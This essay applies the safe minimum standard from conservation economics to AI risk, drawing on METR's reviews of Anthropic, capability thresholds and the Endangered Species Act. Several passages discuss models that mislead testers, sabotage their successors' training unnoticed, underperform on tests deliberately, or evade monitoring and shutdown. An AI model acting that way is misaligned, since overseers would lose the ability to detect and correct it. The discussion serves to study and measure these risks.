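Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, work from particular dangers instead of asking for one overall probability. Their July paper proposes minimum thresholds that all frontier developers could share. For dangers that involve human attackers, it starts from the formula

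expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $1 million and an AI model raises P from 2 to 3 percent, the model adds $10 million of expected harm a year.

Anterola and colleagues calculate the added harm for each type of attack and sum the results. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for published weights, because users can remove the model's safeguards.

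Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Their main evidence of AI's abilities comes from a test in which an AI agent has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. No model from before 2026 completed all the steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic.

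Many of the inputs are weak. The 90 percent confidence interval for the $500 billion figure runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result changes in proportion to that figure. Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline figures for individual types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they based the release factors on their own judgement. They also left out AI's help to defenders. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, which they expect AI to also help prevent. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from these crimes, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

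Their conclusion about public access still holds despite these doubts. Even with the lowest baseline, $100 billion, the added harm would be about $13.6 billion. Access for vetted customers is harder to judge because those estimates are too close to $1 billion. Under the central assumptions, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level, and Anterola and colleagues do not claim that any existing restrictions achieve this.

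The $1 billion line is a loose comparison, as the paper acknowledges, because the law's figure applies to a single incident while the paper's estimate adds up many small crimes over a year. Even if the harm exceeds that line, an expected-value planner would still need to weigh it against the benefits of public access, which the paper does not estimate. If those benefits were $200 billion a year, $67.9 billion of harm could be worth accepting.

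Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed threshold on the dollar estimate either. Developers would have to add safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. The argument for this threshold, that completing the attack marks a real change in ability, would hold even if the estimate of harm proved badly wrong.

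### Biological attacks, where they do not

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but find the data too thin to support a numerical threshold. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Crime surveys and insurance claims will eventually expose a wrong estimate of phishing losses, but an equally bad estimate for an engineered pandemic could go uncorrected until one happened.

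Dividing an attack into stages helps organise what experts know, but it also compounds their errors. The paper uses six stages, from planning to evading detection. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance at each stage, the chance of completing all six is one in a million. If the chance at each stage is 20 percent, the overall chance is 64 in a million. Experts who are wrong by a factor of two at every stage could therefore be wrong by a factor of 64 overall.

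The estimate also depends on which stages and routes the calculation includes. AI helps most with planning and information, and a large gain there adds little to the overall chance of a successful attack while the practical stages remain very difficult. But an attacker who fails at one stage may have another route. If two independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent, so a calculation that assumes a single route would underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues also report early signs that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making the practical stages easier.

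Experiments have not settled how much AI helps would-be attackers. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with AI and those made with the internet alone. The models they tested were much weaker than today's. In Anthropic's later trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested.

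Anterola and colleagues do not model the harm from AI systems that automate AI research, because nothing comparable has happened before. So the probabilities are best for cybercrime, and the expected-value rule works best there, but cybercrime is least relevant to the safe minimum standard because victims can recover from most of the losses. The probabilities are poor for pandemics and loss of control, where victims may not recover.

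### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment

Misalignment is especially hard to estimate because a misaligned model might try to mislead the people testing it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It says it is "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment. Even if readers agreed that "very unlikely" meant 1 to 5 percent and "somewhat likely" meant 55 to 75 percent, the chance that the models have such misalignment and the safeguards fail to prevent catastrophic harm from it would be between 0.25 and 2.25 percent, a ninefold range.

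In October, METR's evaluators reviewed this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

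Their doubt about detection is the most damaging for an expected-value calculation. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment correctly clears 95 percent of safe models. A report on a cleared model would say "low risk" however often the assessment also clears dangerous models, but the remaining probability of danger depends heavily on that rate. If the assessment clears 80 percent of dangerous models, the probability falls only from 10 to 8.6 percent. If it clears 5 percent of them, the probability falls to 0.6 percent.

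A risk that is low because models have limited abilities stays low only while those limits last. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, so an old estimate could soon be useless.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low but said the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. This October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but uncertainty remained. According to that assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot judge those interpretations because Anthropic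 redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### Evidence that would make the probabilities usable

For cyberattacks, the missing evidence is mostly ordinary data. Anterola and colleagues want to replace their assumptions with surveys of victims, records of breaches and ransomware, insurance claims and the incident reports that new laws require. Auditors would also need to measure how often people pass identity checks with false documents, get around a model's safeguards or take over an approved customer's account. Analysts could then carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result and publish a range, not a single figure.

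Estimates of biological risk need a common method, in which specialists from several fields estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with and without AI. They would start from the same baseline and use the same procedure for every company's models. No published study does all of this. RAND's study had a baseline but judged whole plans instead of stages, and outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's trials. A better study would reduce some of the disagreement and make the rest explicit. It still could not check the estimates against real attacks, so a cautious planner should use the upper part of the experts' range.

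Loss of control needs more basic research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the evidence behind their conclusions. Competitors could then try each other's methods, and independent scientists could judge both the companies and their evaluators.

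Such research could, for example, measure the detection rate in the calculation above by planting deceptive models among honest ones, as in the test that Wasil and colleagues proposed. The result would be more informative if the evaluators did not know how many models were deceptive, and if independent researchers repeated the test with each new generation of models. But deception that arises by accident may be harder to find than deception that researchers plant, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

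## Can capability thresholds mark where losses become irreversible?

People who follow the safe minimum standard do not need to know the probability of a loss, but they need to know roughly where the loss would begin. They have to recognise a critical zone, the range in which further decline may become impossible or uneconomic to reverse, while they can still turn back. A fisheries biologist can estimate how many fish remain, but an AI company has no single comparable quantity to watch. Society can also recover from much of the damage AI might do, such as losses to fraud.

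Three possible losses fit the standard better. A developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model, an AI system could carry out sabotage that nobody detects, or AI research could become too fast for people to correct.

| | Fish stock | Published weights | Undetected sabotage | Research beyond correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people can measure | Number and age of the fish | The model's dangerous abilities before release | How often audits find sabotage that testers planted | The pace of progress and the time that human review takes |
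| How well | Fairly well, though the threshold is uncertain | Moderately, since tests can miss abilities | Poorly, since a capable model may hide what it does | Roughly for the pace, hardly at all for the point where review fails |
| How decline happens | Often gradually, then suddenly | All at once | Out of sight, spreading as later models inherit it | Gradually, perhaps feeding on itself |
| Whether people can reverse it | At rising cost, until they can't | They cannot recall the copies but may contain the harm | At some cost if they discover it | At a cost, as long as they can still stop the work |

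Like AI developers, ecologists often cannot locate the thresholds beyond which losses become irreversible. In *Integration of ecological–biological thresholds in conservation decision making*, Mavrommati, Bithas and colleagues attribute this to a lack of long-term data and of techniques for forecasting abrupt or irreversible change. But ecologists can at least study fisheries and lakes that have already collapsed, while AI developers have no earlier collapses to study.

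### Weights, sabotage and research

Publishing weights is the most clearly irreversible of the three acts. Once others have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it or repair its safeguards. The developer loses control all at once, with no chance to notice a decline and change course. Publication is more like releasing a foreign species into a lake than like overfishing, because biologists can help only by studying the species beforehand. A critical zone for weights therefore has to be based on the model's capabilities as assessed before release.

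Publishing a model can't be undone, but the losses it causes may be reversible. If the model helps criminals exploit a software flaw, engineers can fix the flaw, but deaths are permanent if it helps someone create a pathogen that spreads around the world. The threshold should therefore depend on how well society can defend itself, as Ciriacy-Wantrup's economic threshold depends on technology and institutions. It should also allow for capability gains after publication, because users can keep training the model and give it better tools.

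It is harder to say where losses from sabotage become irreversible. In the near term, Anthropic's policy is mainly concerned with AI systems inside AI companies, which could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. According to the policy, sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Engineers who discover that a model has tampered with its successor's training data can discard the successor and pay to retrain it, but if they never find out, the damage stays and later models may inherit it.

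This makes irreversibility depend largely on the quality of the audits. Suppose a new model generation arrives every six months, and each monthly audit has a 20 percent chance of finding any sabotage present. The chance that sabotage goes undetected through all six audits is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26 percent. With a 2 percent detection rate, it is 89 percent. If faster research brings a new generation every three months, even audits with the 20 percent rate miss the sabotage 51 percent of the time. The true figures would probably be higher, because sabotage that escapes one audit is likely to escape the next.

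Losses in conservation can be hidden in a similar way. Mavrommati and colleagues point out that a species may die out long after people have destroyed its habitat. In the meantime, someone counting the animals would find a living population, even though its decline may already be irreversible.

AI research can no longer be corrected once new models arrive faster than people can find and fix the faults in the old ones. At first, people could still stop the work by shutting down the computers. But by then a company or country might depend so heavily on AI that it would refuse to accept the economic losses of a shutdown, much as a fishing region might refuse to close its fishery for thirty years. The loss of control would then be economically irreversible, though it would become physically irreversible only if AI systems could prevent people from shutting them down.

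### Why optimising leads to the edge

Even a planner who knows where the threshold lies may have no reason to stay far from it. Perrings and Pearce (1994), in *Threshold effects and incentives for the conservation of biodiversity*, studied this problem because they associated thresholds with biodiversity loss more than with any other environmental problem of the time. A simple example shows why optimisation pushes activity towards a threshold. A planner can choose up to 200 units of some activity. Each unit brings $1 billion of benefits, but going above 100 units causes a permanent loss of $1,000 billion. The planner chooses exactly 100, because every unit up to that point adds a benefit and no harm, and stopping at 90 would forgo $10 billion.

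Uncertainty changes this only in part. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 120, each unit above 80 adds a 2.5 percent chance of the $1,000 billion loss, or $25 billion of expected harm, for $1 billion of benefit. The planner therefore stops at 80. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 80, each of the first 80 units adds only (0.01/80) × $1,000 billion = $0.125 billion of expected harm. That is still less than the benefit, so the planner goes to 80 and accepts a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold on the way.

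The planner may not be able to rely on prices for a warning either. Mavrommati and colleagues argue that economic valuations often neglect irreversibility and therefore undervalue ecosystems close to a threshold. Similarly, an AI company's revenue could keep rising until it lost control of a model.

For AI, nobody knows the range in which the threshold lies, so a safety margin needs another justification, such as the time people take to notice and respond. Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between Risk Reports, and each report describes models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The latest report can therefore describe models as they were seven months earlier. If progress has doubled in speed, those seven months contain 14 months of progress at the old rate. The policy also requires an analysis within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater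 risks, which shortens the delay if the company notices the increased risk.

People can set a margin for delay by measuring how long a response takes and how fast models improve. The case for any further margin, because the threshold may be much closer than anyone expects, depends on Bishop and Scott's argument that a trustee should be more careful with other people's property than with his own.

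### The thresholds in Anthropic's policy

Two of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one when a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of Covid-19. Crossing either threshold increases the danger but is not irreversible, since Anthropic can withdraw a model from its own servers as long as nobody has stolen the weights.

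Only the threshold for misaligned systems mentions irreversibility in its definition. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and whose sabotage could plausibly make a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. The threshold comes early because it requires only a plausible ability to cause this harm, not evidence that the system would. The recommended requirements also tighten as the danger grows, which suits a critical zone whose boundaries nobody can locate. At first, a developer can argue that its models lack the ability. As that becomes harder to maintain, the developer is likely to need internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive.

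The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation.

The second route requires the company to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. A doubling due to extra staff or computing power would not count.

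Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year's progress would amount to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. The policy also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

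Unlike a minimum fish stock, which is a level, this threshold is a speed, so it does not show how far away the danger is. Whether a speed is safe depends on how quickly people can correct mistakes, and Anthropic does not derive the factor of two from an estimate of that. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. These would give the company something closer to an upper edge of the critical zone.

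### How fast research is accelerating

Anthropic has had trouble measuring its own acceleration. A May review by METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report cited a survey on how people used the models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

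In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The ability to correct a model does not change between 1.97 and 2, so resolving this dispute could not show whether the company was near a point of no return.

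METR published its broader assessment on November 5, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic and about 15 interviews with its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

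The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean the earlier Claude scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

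*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. As long as people choose the goals, they keep a means of correction that the index does not measure.

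In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. A regulator who tested only public releases could therefore easily miss the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers. Doubling overall progress without extra computing power would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of each, so doubling or tripling it through labour alone takes four or nine times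 as much labour. Because new ideas become harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary increase in labour at about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

If she is right, and the hours people spend checking research have not grown, each piece of work now gets about a tenth of the human attention it once did. AI systems could do more of the checking, but that would make undetected sabotage a greater concern.

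On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

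Under the safe minimum standard, people should act on a forecast, because they need to respond before they reach the critical zone. Anthropic's experience supports this. In its October filing, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expects or give a date, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

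Whether doubled progress is dangerous depends on how long correction takes. Suppose a new model generation normally takes 26 weeks and a thorough outside assessment takes 11, as METR's did. At double speed, a generation takes 13 weeks, which leaves two weeks to act on the findings before the next generation arrives. At triple speed, a generation takes less than nine weeks, so the next one would arrive before the assessment was finished. If fixing the faults took another two months, people would already be falling behind at double speed.

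Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. The company also plans to publish Risk Reports that an outside expert has reviewed. None of these measures pauses development, though the policy promises delays in some situations that depend on competitors. A fishery manager who followed the safe minimum standard would cut the catch when the stock entered the critical zone, whereas Anthropic's plan is closer to monitoring more while development continues.

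### Compute, loss and test scores

Because abilities are hard to measure directly, policy makers often use training compute instead, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can work out this number before a model exists, and outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a model's abilities. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

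On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world.

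Every improvement in algorithms makes the problem worse. If developers become three times as efficient each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. A fixed compute threshold would therefore allow increasingly capable models. Fishery managers have the same problem when they limit the number of boats and the owners install better sonar.

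*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covered most models, not all, and that the strongest might still have used more compute. A compute limit would remain useful if the most dangerous abilities appeared only in those models. Compute can help regulators identify some of the developers they should examine, but it is weak evidence of how close a model is to a point of no return.

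In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, the proposal ties permission to proceed to people's ability to correct AI.

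Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from trial and error. Radar Digital gives his figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different data, but the Sonnet figures come from a single company. A limit on loss alone could also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may bring its own alignment risks.

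Anthropic would instead combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. These measures are closer to the possible losses, but tests can miss abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on November 20 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A test that models nearly always pass cannot show how much further they have improved. Anthropic's policy also states that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

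The worst error for the safe minimum standard is failing to detect a model's ability, because the developer then thinks the critical zone is further away than it is. A false alarm causes a delay that people can end when they discover the mistake, but a missed ability may lead to a loss they cannot reverse. Thresholds based on test scores should therefore be well below the level that worries the evaluators.

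### Practices instead of quantities

Ciriacy-Wantrup avoided relying on unreliable quantities by prescribing practices or conditions instead, such as enough oxygen in a river. For AI, the equivalent would be a condition that keeps correction possible, whatever a model's abilities turn out to be.

A developer could adopt rules that don't require anyone to know exactly where the threshold lies. For example, it could keep an earlier model that it trusts and the means to restart work from it. It could forbid any model to work on its successor until independent auditors had examined the current model. It could also offer a model through its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights, so that it did most of its learning while it could still withdraw the model.

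*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, with independent audits, and shift much of it from improving AI's capabilities to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, by about a year. They consider that year insufficient on its own and want governments to use it to prepare stronger measures. In Ciriacy-Wantrup's terms, the cap would slow the approach to the critical zone but would not prevent entry into it.

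A rule about practices still needs definitions, and companies have a reason to interpret them in their own favor. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that no classification can perfectly identify the work that improves AI's abilities. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt work that speeds up AI, and they want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects. This is consistent with the safe minimum standard, which would accept the effort wasted by a broad definition to avoid the irreversible loss that a narrow one might allow.

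Ciriacy-Wantrup also required each practice to work at the lowest cost. If auditing models before they help build their successors prevented sabotage as reliably as halting all research, the standard would favour the audits because they would cost less. But nobody has shown that such audits are reliable enough, and a company could follow every prescribed step while its control over its models declined. Prescribing practices reduces the need to locate the threshold, but someone must still measure whether those practices work.

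### Measurements that would locate a critical zone

For sabotage, the most useful measurement is the share of planted cases that auditors find before a model helps to train its successor. Testers would vary the models' abilities and the subtlety of the sabotage, and time how long engineers took to undo the damage. If detection fell steadily, say from 95 to 80 to 60 percent over three model generations, developers could see a critical zone approaching and stop before it. But they would get no warning if detection stayed at 95 percent and then collapsed once models learned to recognise the tests.

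For automated research, evaluators would have to compare the time between model generations with the time people need to find, understand and correct a fault. Only the first is fairly easy to observe from outside. They would also need to know whether faster research leads to further acceleration. To test this, a company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, assign similar projects at random and compare their progress. Repeating the experiment with each generation would show whether the benefit was growing or levelling off.

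Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessors have. The oversight measure matters most for judging irreversibility, because a company could automate most of its research and remain outside the critical zone if people could still catch and reverse mistakes.

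For published weights, researchers could track how much users improve existing public models in the first year and how long defenders take to adapt to new abilities. Suppose users typically raised a model's score on a test of dangerous skills by 15 points, and defenders could cope with a score of up to 60. Developers should then not publish the weights of any model that scores above 45, and should lower that limit further to allow for errors in the test. This zone would be the easiest of the three to locate, at least for cyberattacks, where defenders get frequent evidence of how well they are coping. For pandemics, the evidence would have to come from exercises and expert judgement, so the margin would need to be much larger.

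## What cost is intolerable, and who decides?

Even if AI developers could locate the critical zone, Bishop's safe minimum standard would let them enter it once the cost of staying out became intolerable. The standard gives no figure for such a cost, so critics can object that it decides nothing. Suppose two officials agree that delaying an AI model for three months would cost society $20 billion and remove a real possibility of irreversible catastrophe, but disagree about whether that cost is tolerable. Both can claim to follow the standard, which gives no way to tell which of them is wrong. An official could even make the decision first and then call the cost tolerable or intolerable to justify it.

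Economists who know the standard well accept part of this. Bishop and Scott admit that many people find it "confusing or downright unsatisfactory" because of its exceptions. Seidl and Tisdell argue that traditional cost-benefit analysis cannot provide a workable test for "unacceptably large" costs, because what counts as unacceptable depends on social values and institutions.

But even a vague limit is enough to decide cases far from it. For the United States, $3 million a year is clearly not an intolerable cost for protecting the condor. The rule also makes protection the default, which continues unless the people in charge agree that its cost is intolerable. The objection does show that close cases depend on who applies the rule and how, so an AI version would need a procedure for deciding them.

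### A limit that shows when to act

Farmer and Randall (1998), in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*, use intolerable cost to determine when a society must start protecting a resource. A society that is less willing to make sacrifices has to act earlier.

Suppose a region could rebuild its fish stock for 2 percent of its income if it started when the stock was at 80 percent of its natural level. The cost would rise to 5 percent of income if it waited until the stock fell to 60 percent, and to 15 percent if it waited until 40 percent. A region willing to give up 15 percent of its income can wait until the stock falls to 40 percent, but one willing to give up only 5 percent has to start by 60 percent. If it waits longer, it must either lose the fish or pay more than its limit. A region can choose when to start without knowing what the fish are worth, as long as it knows how fast the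 cost of rescue rises.

The cost of halting AI probably rises too, as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it. If a pause would cost 1 percent of national income this year and 6 percent in three years, a country unwilling to lose more than 3 percent cannot wait that long to decide, so its limit is a reason to act early. Somebody still has to choose that limit, but they can do so before any particular company or model is at stake.

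Farmer and Randall also respond to critics who say it is inconsistent to abandon the reasoning that justifies business as usual when a loss is irreversible. They reply that economists' usual measure of social welfare may be too incomplete to settle such cases, and that many moral positions support a switch to the standard. In a 1995 paper that Bishop and Scott discuss, Randall and Farmer examined three major schools of ethics and found that all three support considering such protection for later generations. But people who agree to consider it may still disagree about how much to pay for it.

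Randall and Farmer proposed an "extraordinary decision process" for that disagreement. The standard would hold by default, and society could relax it only after a more thorough inquiry than it gives routine policy. This answers the vagueness objection well if the process is demanding in practice. American law has had such a process since 1978.

### How much protection has cost

The exception matters less if protection is usually cheap, as Ciriacy-Wantrup expected. Bishop compared the $3 million for the condor with about one percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He thought the $3 million was probably too high, because it was based on oil staying at around $10 a barrel. If the price rose, the oil in the ground would gain value and society would lose less by leaving it there.

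Another economist, Paul O'Connell, asked what it would cost to save every threatened species. At the time, the federal government listed 188 threatened species and subspecies of American mammals, birds and reptiles. If each had cost as much as the condor, saving them all would have cost $564 million a year, nearly twice what Americans spent on chewing gum. Bishop replied that the condor was unusual because it nested on land that was promising for oil, and that most species would cost much less. This is plausible, but he left the total to future research.

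Whether a cost is intolerable depends partly on how economists measure it. In his 1972 paper, Bishop explains that the cost to society of protecting the condor is the extra expense of getting the same amount of oil elsewhere, not the full value of the oil. If a quantity of oil costs $8 million to produce in the condor's habitat and $9 million in another field, leaving it in the habitat costs $1 million. He also warns against counting land-use rules that California needed for other reasons as a cost of protecting the condor.

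The same method would lower many estimates of the cost of delaying AI. Suppose a hospital could do a job for $50 million with a new model and for $60 million with an existing one. Withholding the new model then costs $10 million, regardless of what the hospital would have paid the new model's developer.

Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998) noted in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* that case studies of the standard were rare, and added two on endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin River systems. They found that the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act was consistent with the standard. Such cases suggest that a country can run a conservation policy with a cost exception, but they are too few to show that protection is usually cheap, especially for global problems such as climate change.

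### Exceptions under the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 originally resembled Ciriacy-Wantrup's version of the standard, which had no exception for cost. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act prohibited the Tellico Dam from flooding part of the Little Tennessee River, because the dam threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Although construction was well advanced and Congress had kept paying for it, the Court found that Congress had meant the Act to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

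Congress created an exception the same year. It set up the Endangered Species Committee, often called the "God Squad", which consists of six senior federal officials and a representative of each affected state. Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) lists what the committee must find before it exempts a project:

- The project has no reasonable and prudent alternatives.
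- Its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species, and it is in the public interest.
- It is of regional or national significance.
- Neither the agency nor the applicant has made an irreversible commitment of resources that rules out alternatives.

At least five members must vote for the exemption in person and order reasonable measures to limit the harm. These conditions are more definite than the word "intolerable", but easier to meet than Bishop's test. A project can qualify because its benefits are clearly greater, even if society could bear to do without it.

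The committee has made a final decision on only three applications, according to *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026). In early 1979, it unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, but Congress exempted the dam later that year in a law on energy and water spending. Also in early 1979, the committee unanimously exempted the Grayrocks Dam, which threatened the whooping crane.

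In the third case, the federal Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44 timber sales in Oregon that threatened the northern spotted owl. The Secretary of the Interior rejected 31 of them as unsuitable, and in 1992 a divided committee exempted the other 13. Environmental groups sued, alleging that the White House had privately contacted committee members. A federal appeals court ruled that the law barred such contacts and ordered a hearing to find out what had happened. The bureau then withdrew the sales, so the court never decided whether the exemptions were justified.

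The committee did not meet again until March 31, 2026, when it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. It used a previously unused clause, under which the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. Newsday reported that the world was experiencing oil shocks at the time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that lawsuits over endangered species could halt production in the Gulf and disrupt military operations. The members generally thought they had no discretion to refuse and voted unanimously for the exemption.

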